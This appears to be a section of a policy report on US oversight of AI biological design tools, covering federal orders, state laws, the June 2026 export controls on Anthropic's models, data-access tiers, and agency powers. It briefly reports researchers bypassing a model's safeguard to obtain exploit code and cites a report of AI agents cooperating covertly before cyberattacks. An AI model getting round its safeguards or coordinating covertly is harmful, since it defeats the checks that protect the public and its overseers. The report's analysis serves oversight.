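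The order's wording left other gaps. The reporting duty applied to "companies", although universities and non-profits produce many design tools. The model also had to be a potential "dual-use foundation model", which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. A developer of the 7-billion-parameter model could have argued that it did not meet this definition, however much computing was used to train it. A tool trained mainly on protein shapes might not have counted as using "sequence data".

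Computing thresholds are practical because developers can estimate how much computing a project will use before it starts, and regulators can check the figure without understanding the biology. But the figure doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A threshold low enough to catch the small model in the example would also catch harmless models of the same size, such as one for breeding wheat. Hopkins suggests that officials choosing which biological models to evaluate should also consider the type of training data, how general the model is and how easily it works with other models. Such a test would be more accurate but would require expert judgement.

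President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Academies still finished the risk study that the order had commissioned through DoD. The 2026 screening policy kept the idea of making grant recipients buy DNA from screened suppliers, but the reporting threshold for biological models did not return.

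### What applies to developers now

Several policies and voluntary arrangements have appeared since then. The table shows whether each one applies to a specialised, open-weight design tool, such as a genome language model that a university publishes for anyone to download.

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Does it reach such a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No, it directs federal agencies | No, and it encourages open-weight release |
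| CAISI testing agreements | No, companies join voluntarily | Only if the developer volunteers |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | No, it selects models by hacking ability |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | No, its signers are six large AI companies |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Only as promises, except where state law applies | Only if the tool's developer writes one |
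| California and New York laws | Yes, for the largest developers | No, their computing threshold is too high |
| Export controls | Yes | Possibly before publication, but hardly after it |

The biosecurity section of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) deals mostly with DNA orders. It calls for mandatory screening by federally funded institutions and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The plan also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate advanced AI systems for national security risks, including biological ones. The policy archive AGORA classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector (*2025 AI Action Plan*).

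CAISI is part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and reorganized it in June 2025. Its tasks include unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). It has no power to demand a model or block a release, so it depends on agreements with developers.

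OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part. This access is valuable, particularly for general-purpose models that can operate design tools. But the announcement doesn't mention biology or design tools, and all five companies are best known for general-purpose models.

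Hopkins argues that a very small number of biological models pose risks comparable to those of the most advanced general-purpose systems, and that CAISI should offer to evaluate them too. CAISI could do so under its present mandate. But the developer of an open-weight tool would have to agree to an evaluation before publishing the tool, because a later evaluation could only inform the public about a tool people had already downloaded.

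The newer federal measures concentrate on hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order selects models by their cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at designing viruses but poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licences and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The White House finished the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it.

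On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor might examine how the companies' chatbots handle requests about pathogens, but the accord doesn't cover the universities and non-profits that publish design tools.

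### Why developers' safeguards don't transfer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that describes which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. All three include the ability to give serious help with biological weapons. The frameworks have led to safeguards, and the companies can tighten the frameworks much faster than a legislature can amend a law, but no federal agency can object if the companies loosen them.

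Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such set of safeguards, in this case against hacking. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block those that look harmful, including many borderline requests that are probably innocent. Staff also study patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic accepts that some users will get past these defences, but tries to make this difficult and to notice when it happens.

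Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own servers. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, and no one monitors for misuse. Refusals are also of limited use in a design tool that takes a protein shape and returns amino acids, because the input doesn't include the user's purpose.

The Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from the training data, and the model performed worse on those viruses as a result. This safeguard stays in place when someone downloads the model, but many virus genomes are public, so a skilled user can try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Pannu also carried out a safety evaluation. The team took both steps voluntarily, so another developer could skip them without breaking any rule.

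### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, turns some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a sufficiently large model must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

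Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with no lower figure for biology. Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times as much training compute to reach it. SB 53 also covers only models that have general output and can be adapted to many tasks, which excludes specialised design tools. The laws are more relevant to agents. If a large company's general-purpose model runs a free design tool for a customer, as Claude did in Anthropic's protein experiment, the company has to address the risk in its framework, but the tool's developer has no duty under either law.

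The Trump administration has tried several ways of discouraging state AI laws. The Action Plan ties some federal funding to how heavily a state regulates AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and Commerce to identify the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. As of a July 2026 Congressional Research Service review, federal requirements for testing advanced models existed only in proposed bills, one of them still a discussion draft.

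Neither state law covers design tools, so a federal override would mainly affect the general-purpose models that operate them. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, the largest developers would return to voluntary commitments on biological weapons.

### The June 2026 export controls

The administration showed that it could stop a model within hours. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either version. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

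Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public notice or comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the 2018 power before.

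Reuters, whose reporters saw the letter, said in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the stated reason was that second risk. The underlying concern was hacking. Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws.

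Biology appears to have played no part, since neither the reported contents of the letter nor either side's account of the dispute mentions it. But biological risk was already part of the wider debate. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called two days earlier for mandatory outside testing of models in four areas, including biological weapons.

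Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let approved US organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list of users at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious bypasses.

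Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone using Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies for years that remote use of software was not an export, and that a bill before Congress would add the power to control such use. The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought Congress should set proper standards. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

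Members of both parties complained about the process. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick what criteria Commerce had applied and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve such letters. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

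### Could export controls stop a design tool?

A letter like the one sent in June would have a more natural legal basis if it concerned a biological design tool. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce can also send these letters about activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. If officials learned that a company's design tool was helping a foreign weapons program, they could use that ground instead of arguing about military intelligence.

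Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. The publisher of an open-weight tool makes its weights available to everyone, while a company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't send them to users, so the argument about remote use would not arise for open-weight tools. But export rules generally exempt published material, and Harvard Law Review suggests that even Anthropic might have used the exception for widely disseminated software. The publisher of a free tool would have a stronger claim to that exception.

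Commerce might therefore have to act before publication. Once thousands of people had copies, an order to the original developer would achieve very little. But Commerce would first have to know that the tool existed, and since the 2023 order was revoked, developers do not have to report that they are training one. A developer who received a letter could also argue that the exemption protects publishing, and that stopping it would restrict free speech.

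Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Their point about export controls applies even more strongly to design tools, which are often small enough to run on modest equipment and come from research groups in many countries.

### Controlling the training data

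If a published model can't be recalled, a government might instead control the biological data that would make the next one dangerous. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes tiered controls on such data. The proposal follows an appeal to prevent the misuse of biological AI, which more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA.

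The proposal sorts datasets into Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. The name recalls the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Most data would stay open. Each higher level would add restrictions to those of the level below. The controls would focus on new data about viruses, especially functional data, which record what a virus does as well as its sequence.

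For example, the genome sequence of a common plant virus alone gives a model little help with human disease. A table of how each of thousands of mutations changed a virus's ability to infect human cells would be much more useful, both to a vaccine designer and to someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, applies the same approach to pathogen data in more detail.

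Access controls can range from simple registration to strict supervision. Hopkins describes a similar range, from open access to identity checks to access only for accredited users, and cites GISAID, an international flu virus database that already verifies its users. Bloomfield and colleagues cite NIH's All of Us program and the UK's OpenSAFELY as precedents from medicine. Both let researchers study sensitive health records under controlled conditions. With OpenSAFELY, researchers send their analysis to the computer that holds the records and receive only the results.

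A model trained on restricted data inside a secure computer keeps much of what it learned, so a team that removed its weights and published them would release part of the data's value. Controls would therefore have to cover models trained on the highest tiers of data as well as the data itself. Hopkins recommends controlling access to model outputs if they increase pandemic risk.

There is good evidence that training data affect how well a model handles virus-related tasks. ESM3, a protein model, did substantially worse on these tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data, and Evo 2 showed a similar weakness. The proposal also fits the National Academies' finding that virus design lacks functional data rather than sequences. Functional data are expensive to collect and mostly don't exist yet, so a control could still take effect before most of them are produced.

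The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 also imply a drawback to withholding data, because a model that is worse at virus tasks is also worse at helping people design vaccines and antiviral drugs. Access tiers are better than deleting the data because approved researchers could still train models on it. Tiers would still disadvantage people who have trouble getting approval, such as students or scientists in countries without recognised institutions.

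An outbreak would be the hardest test of the proposal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 blog post, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed data on a new and dangerous human virus. Those data might have been placed in a restricted tier just when openness was most valuable. A rule could allow rapid release in an emergency, but someone would need the authority to declare one within days and the confidence to use that authority. This problem seems solvable if the rule includes the exception from the start.

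Nobody has settled how much data the controls would need to cover. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, asks whether restricting data linked to human pathogens would be enough, or whether a model could learn the same things from broader biological data. If a model could learn most of what matters about human viruses from data on animal viruses, controls limited to human pathogens would fail, and broader controls would burden much of biology.

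### Regulate models, data or neither?

The arguments for exempting computational work from the 2026 research policy are that a design alone is harmless and that science benefits from openness. Both also count against new controls on models and data. Opponents can add that licensing would slow much work unrelated to pathogens to inconvenience a few malicious people, who might use a foreign model anyway. This is a strong argument against broad rules, but it relies on screening to catch dangerous designs, and screening still has gaps.

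The case for regulating models starts from those gaps. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The June episode supports his point about triggers, although it concerned hacking. Commerce had no published standard for when a bypass was serious enough to justify shutting down a model, so it improvised one in a private letter. Anthropic objected to that process but supported a legal power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but that alone is not a reason to reject them.

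Rules for models are easiest to enforce against companies that run large systems on their own servers. These companies are few and known to regulators, and each can change a safeguard for all its users at once. Design tools come from many more developers, and a small laboratory could train one without attracting attention. For these tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access tiers similar to those for data. A developer would assess the tool's risk, then decide which users to admit and how to verify them. Managed access also gives the developer a record of how people use the tool, which a free download can't provide.

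Managed access is currently voluntary, and it is difficult for academic developers, who gain recognition when others use their software. Few have staff to check applications for access. A funder could pay for these checks and require managed access, from the day of release, for the few tools that an expert assessment found most dangerous.

Copying also weakens data controls. Public databases already hold millions of virus sequences, and no rule can retrieve them from everyone who has them. A single leak from a restricted database could make its data equally impossible to retrieve. However, functional data on the most dangerous traits usually come from long experiments in a limited number of laboratories, which are much easier to identify than the developers of small models. A laboratory can deposit such data in a controlled database before any copies circulate.

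The federal government is well placed to start because it pays for much of this research and is collecting data for AI itself. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. The Action Plan calls for secure computing at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy so that researchers can use restricted federal data under supervision. Without waiting for Congress, agencies could use those systems for a narrow tier of virus data and require grant recipients to deposit such data there.

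Such a condition would apply only to recipients of federal funding. Hopkins warns that automated laboratories could soon run thousands of experiments and produce large new datasets on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion. No federal data rule would stop a privately funded company from publishing data it produced this way, or from training a model on the data and releasing the weights.

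## What HHS, DHS and DoD can each do

HHS, DHS and DoD would lead much of the federal response if someone used privately published data to build a dangerous virus. HHS protects public health, DHS guards against terrorism and other threats at home, and DoD protects its own forces and defends the country against foreign attack. All three have laboratories, experts and large budgets, but they have much less power over the earlier stages. None of them can order a private developer to test a biological design tool or delay its release.

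### HHS: research, disease control and medicine

Four HHS agencies matter most for AI-designed DNA. NIH funds research, CDC tracks and controls disease, FDA decides which medical products companies may sell, and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) prepares for emergencies.

NIH's power comes from its grants. It can refuse to pay for an experiment, ask for changes, and attach conditions on how a laboratory buys DNA or shares data. It also influences which AI tools exist, because it pays for much of the data that biologists use to train them. But an applicant NIH turns down can usually do the same experiment legally with private money.

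NIH both funds research and oversees its risks, and these jobs can conflict. Its staff and outside reviewers look for important research to support, and an experiment on how a virus becomes more transmissible can be both important and dangerous. Strict oversight means delaying or rejecting projects that NIH's own experts admire. Reluctance to do so may be one reason NIH referred so few projects for department-level review under the older policies.

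There is still a good argument for having the funder review projects first. NIH reads proposals before the work begins, employs scientists who understand them, and can ask for a safer design without going to court. A separate regulator would first have to find out that the project existed. The 2026 research policy's independent board reduces the conflict mainly for projects that NIH has already recognized as risky, because NIH decides which proposals to send to the board. The policy exempts purely computational design, so NIH has almost nothing to police there.

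CDC has a similar conflict, because it operates laboratories that hold select agents while helping to run the Select Agent Program. It also has two powers that don't depend on federal funding. Under its import rules, anyone who brings an infectious biological agent into the United States needs a CDC permit. The rules cover bioengineered and artificial microorganisms that can cause communicable disease in people, so they would apply to importing a newly designed virus that is on no list, but not to making the virus in the United States from a design received as a file.

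CDC can also detain travellers who arrive from abroad or move between states if they may be carrying certain infectious diseases. The president sets the list of diseases by executive order, and it includes broad categories, such as pandemic influenza and severe acute respiratory syndromes, that might well cover a designed virus. If they didn't, the president could quickly add the disease it causes.

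Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act lets HHS make rules that it judges necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. An HHS Secretary might try to use it to make every DNA supplier screen orders, but that would be legally risky. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a CDC ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, reasoning that the measures Congress listed in the section, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, show what kinds of rules the section allows. DNA screening is more closely connected to disease than evictions are, but most synthetic DNA is not infectious, and a supplier could argue that screening is unlike any measure Congress listed.

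CDC's other main task is detecting outbreaks. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) describes three main data sources: symptoms that emergency departments record, pathogens in sewage, and cases that doctors and laboratories confirm. About 3,000 state, local, tribal and territorial health departments share this work, and states send their data to CDC voluntarily. CDC officials also told GAO that they still rely on "astute clinicians", who may call a health department about a strange illness before it appears in any database.

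Nabi (2026) argues in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that CDC built its genetic surveillance to follow the natural evolution of known pathogens, so it can't detect an AI-designed one that resembles nothing in nature. This is a fair criticism of tests that look for known sequences, but not of the whole system. Patients with a designed virus would still have symptoms, and their doctors would notice when the usual tests came back negative. The main problem would be the delay, which could be very serious if the virus spread before people felt ill.

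FDA has more power over private biotechnology companies than any other HHS agency. A company that designs a protein drug with AI must apply to FDA before testing it on people, and FDA can block the trial or refuse to approve the drug, even if the company has never received a grant. But FDA's authority depends on what the product is for. The same protein sold only for laboratory research doesn't need approval as a drug, and neither does the model that designed it.

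In an emergency, FDA's job is to get vaccines, drugs and tests to people quickly. It can approve a treatment for a lethal pathogen based on animal studies when infecting volunteers would be unethical. It can also authorize emergency use of an unapproved product once the HHS Secretary declares that the circumstances justify it. That declaration can be based on a finding by HHS, DHS or DoD, including a DHS finding of a heightened risk of attack. FDA can therefore authorize a product before an outbreak begins, and the same procedure would cover a designed pathogen.

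The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) leads the federal medical response to disasters and public health emergencies. It manages the national stockpile of medicines and equipment, and its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take promising products through the expensive last stages of development. ASPR also published the voluntary HHS guidance on DNA screening. It has large purchasing power, but it can't inspect a laboratory or stop a project that someone else funds.

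A stockpile works best against threats officials have predicted. An existing vaccine may do little against a virus designed to escape it, so AI design strengthens the case for factories that can switch to a new vaccine within weeks.

HHS's record on emergencies is also a concern. GAO added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List in January 2022, partly because HHS had relied on incomplete and inconsistent data during the COVID-19 pandemic. As of January 2025, 83 of GAO's recommendations on preparing for and responding to such emergencies were still outstanding. These problems are not specific to AI, but HHS would depend on many of the same systems to respond to an outbreak of a virus designed with AI.

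### Material threat determinations

HHS and DHS both help decide which medical defences the government buys against an attack. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Secretary of Homeland Security must assess current and emerging chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and determine which pose a material threat to the population that is serious enough to affect national security. HHS then assesses how each of these agents would affect public health and whether the country needs a countermeasure. If so, HHS can use a special fund to buy one, even if it is still years from FDA approval.

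The system exists because an anthrax treatment has few ordinary customers, so a company needs some assurance that the government will buy it. A material threat determination can also support an emergency authorization by FDA, but the determination gives DHS no power over anyone who might make the agent.

DHS could in principle make a determination about an organism that exists only as a computer design, because the law covers emerging threats. But the intelligence would have to be very specific, since HHS could not work out which vaccine to order from a warning that some group is designing viruses with AI.

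### DHS and its weapons office

DHS's most direct physical power is at the border, where its officers can open packages and hold biological material that arrives without the right permit. Inside the country, the department mostly detects threats, analyses them and trains local responders. It regulated security at high-risk chemical facilities until its authority expired in July 2023, but it has never had an equivalent program for biology laboratories.

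From December 2017 until 2026, much of DHS's biological work belonged to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office. DHS created the office by merging several smaller ones, and Congress established it by statute a year later. Sherman (2024), a GAO director, explains in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that the statute made the office responsible for coordinating with other agencies and developing DHS strategy and policy. This work covered a broad subject that included protecting the country against the "development" of unauthorized biological agents. Congress did not give the office power to license or inspect people doing dangerous design work, though the word "development" might seem to cover such work.

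### The 2024 study of AI and weapons

The office's main contribution on AI was a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which President Biden requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. The office finished it in April 2024, and DHS published it that June. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), experts from DHS, the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and outside testing groups contributed.

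DHS's WMD office warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attacks easier to plan and carry out, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, expected AI to lower barriers for everyone, including people with bad intentions, according to GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. Callahan wanted to limit the danger without losing the benefits for chemistry and biology.

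The office concluded that known limitations in US biological and chemical security rules, combined with greater use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. It considered laboratory access a remaining hurdle. But it noted that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*. Later experiments, in which AI companies ordered laboratory work from contractors, make that warning seem well judged.

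The office also found that AI companies took differing approaches to safety and had "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats. It identified a further problem in government. The country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research, and the spread of AI work across agencies made it harder to share information. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the main proposals:

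- a standard framework for releasing AI models, with outside testing before release and reporting of hazards afterwards;
- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers use for training;
- customer checks for high-risk tools and services;
- an official in each biological laboratory who would watch over the step from digital design to physical material.

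The office also wanted federal guidance on biological design tools, with finer distinctions about when developers should release code and model weights. Many of these ideas have since reappeared. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed tiers of access to biological data in 2026, and the 2026 screening policy requires DNA suppliers to verify their customers.

The study had no legal force. A DHS spokesperson said the office that wrote it would "explore how to operationalize" the recommendations through existing federal coordination groups and related work led by the White House. The office also planned to include AI in its threat and risk assessments, and in its planning and purchasing for federal, state and local partners. President Trump revoked the order that prompted the study the following January, and the office has since closed.

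### What GAO found

GAO had criticized the office and its programs for years. The best-known program was BioWatch, which DHS set up in 2003 to give early warning of a biological attack. About 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, sample the air in more than 30 areas around the country, and laboratories test the samples. The National Academies concluded in 2011 that DHS had deployed the system too quickly to test it sufficiently. In 2015, GAO reported that DHS still had a limited understanding of what the system could do.

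In 2019 DHS began work on a replacement for BioWatch. GAO warned that the new system might produce more false alarms, and recommended in 2021 that DHS properly assess whether the technology was ready before each major purchasing decision. As of March 2024, DHS had not shown that it was doing so. Even an improved BioWatch might miss an AI-designed organism, because its laboratories look for the genetic signatures of known agents.

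GAO was less critical of the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines information from health surveillance systems across the government. In 2023, GAO said the center's plans lacked clear measures of success. DHS supplied a new strategy in February 2025, and GAO closed the recommendation. DHS had carried out nine of the 13 recommendations GAO had made to the office before Sherman's testimony.

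Staff morale was also poor. Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale* reports that the office's statutory authority lapsed in December 2023 and that about two dozen employees, roughly a tenth of the staff, left over six months. The continuing loss of experts and an uncertain legal future left the office badly placed to lead on a technology changing as fast as AI.

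### How Congress dispersed the office

The Trump administration proposed dismantling the office, and Congress agreed in the DHS appropriations act for fiscal 2026. The act no longer funds the office as a separate body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). Section 4 of the act gives effect to an explanatory statement with instructions for dividing up the office's work. The statement's list of transfers is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, and the table shows those most relevant to biology.

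| Work | New home in DHS | Fiscal 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and detection planning for all these weapons | Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans | $33.2 million |
| National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Office of the Secretary | $24.0 million |
| Biological Support Program | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $83.7 million |
| Research on detection and forensics for all these weapons | Science and Technology Directorate | $50.0 million |

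The Biological Support Program appears to be BioWatch's funding line, though the statement doesn't mention BioWatch by name. The closure did not affect the power to make a material threat determination, because that power always belonged to the Secretary. The officials whose risk assessments could inform a determination are now in the policy office.

Congress told the DHS Secretary to appoint one senior civil servant to coordinate this work across the department, and to explain within 90 days how DHS would avoid "degradation" of the office's former work. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects the coordinator to have much less influence than the assistant secretary who ran the office. Coyle also notes that federal law still describes the closed office because Congress has not rewritten the statute that created it.

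Some of the transfers make sense. Customs officers operate the radiation scanners at ports, so their agency can reasonably manage them, and FEMA already runs much of DHS's training. Splitting up the biology work is harder to justify, because an engineer developing a new air sensor in the science directorate needs to know which threats worry the risk assessors and what equipment BioWatch's local partners can operate. Until 2026 all these people worked in or with the same office, but now they answer to different parts of DHS.

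However, GAO found in August 2018, eight months after the merger, that several parts of DHS were still buying chemical detectors and helping cities prepare without department-wide direction. The merged office took until December 2019 to issue a chemical defence strategy and until September 2021 to issue a plan for carrying it out.

In February 2026 Nabi proposed strengthening the office by giving it the power to enforce mandatory DNA screening. Nabi also noted that the statute behind the biosurveillance center concerns early warning of biological events and does not authorize the center to assess a technology before release. Moving the center to the Secretary's office did not change that.

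### What DHS is doing now

The Science and Technology Directorate has become DHS's most visible biodefense office. In September 2026, its leaders said that biosurveillance was one of their top three priorities and that they planned "large investments" in it (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway, where a single site may hold about 16 technologies, and it is considering expanding to Austin, Miami and Seattle. In September it also opened a prize competition for AI methods of identifying biological threats.

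These projects are useful, but they use AI to find a threat only after its release. DHS also has a laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, that helps work out what an emerging threat can do. Its scientists could study a suspicious designed organism once someone had a sample. Neither the laboratory nor the directorate has authority over the design software.

Two bills might soon give DHS a larger role in the security of biotechnology companies. A bipartisan group of senators and representatives announced them on 24 September 2026 (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*). The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act would require DHS to plan how to protect the industry, identify its key companies and contact them. The Protecting Biological Data Act would treat systems that handle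 genomic sequences as critical infrastructure. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would hold joint exercises with biotechnology companies and get new staff for data security.

These bills would support the access controls that researchers have proposed for biological data, because better security would make it harder to steal a restricted dataset or the weights of an unpublished model. But the bills would not let DHS question a company that chose to publish the same data or weights. Like the DNA screening bills, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

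### DoD: defence, research money and purchasing

DoD develops detectors, protective equipment, vaccines and treatments for troops who might face a biological weapon, and runs laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. The law generally keeps the armed forces out of domestic law enforcement, so DoD has no role in policing private laboratories apart from the emergency help that the Attorney General can request. It can't send inspectors to a private laboratory just because the research there looks worrying.

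Military and civilian medicine are less strictly separated. In early August 2026, NIH and DoD signed an agreement for NIH to transfer money to DoD's chemical and biological defence office. *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the office will use the money to award contracts and grants for treatments, tests and protective equipment for use against pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as weapons. NIH contributes its data and early research, and DoD contributes its purchasing staff. BARDA already does similar work inside HHS, so the two departments will need to agree on who pays for what.

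DoD also funds biological research, so it can impose the same kinds of grant conditions as NIH. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 245*, reproduced by AGORA, gives DoD until mid-December 2026, one year after enactment, to require that certain biological data from this research be stored in a form that is easy to use with AI.

Section 245 is mainly meant to help AI developers, but it also requires tiered cybersecurity and access controls and lets DoD make exceptions for data with national security implications. DoD could use these provisions to keep its most dangerous virus data in a restricted database. However, the section's reach is small because it applies only to research "entirely funded" by DoD. If a university combined DoD money with even a modest NIH grant, the resulting data would apparently fall outside it.

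According to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, Section 246 requires DoD to report to Congress on what emerging biotechnologies mean for national security, propose improvements to its biotechnology strategy, and consider whether a research competition would be worthwhile. A strategy can direct DoD's own money and attention, but it creates no duties for anyone outside the department.

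### What DoD can demand as a customer

Purchasing may be DoD's best way of influencing private AI companies, because DoD can set terms for what it buys without regulating anyone. Congress has already used this approach against particular suppliers. Section 851 of the same act bars certain Chinese biotechnology companies from federal funding, and section 1532 bars DoD from using AI systems from DeepSeek and other companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These bans depend on who made the product, so they don't cover an American tool that could design a toxin.

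Section 1533 comes closer to testing the AI models themselves. It requires DoD to set up a team to assess models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that DoD may buy later. The requirements don't single out biological risk, but the team must set the level of assessment according to how risky a model's use is, and could treat biology as a high-risk use.

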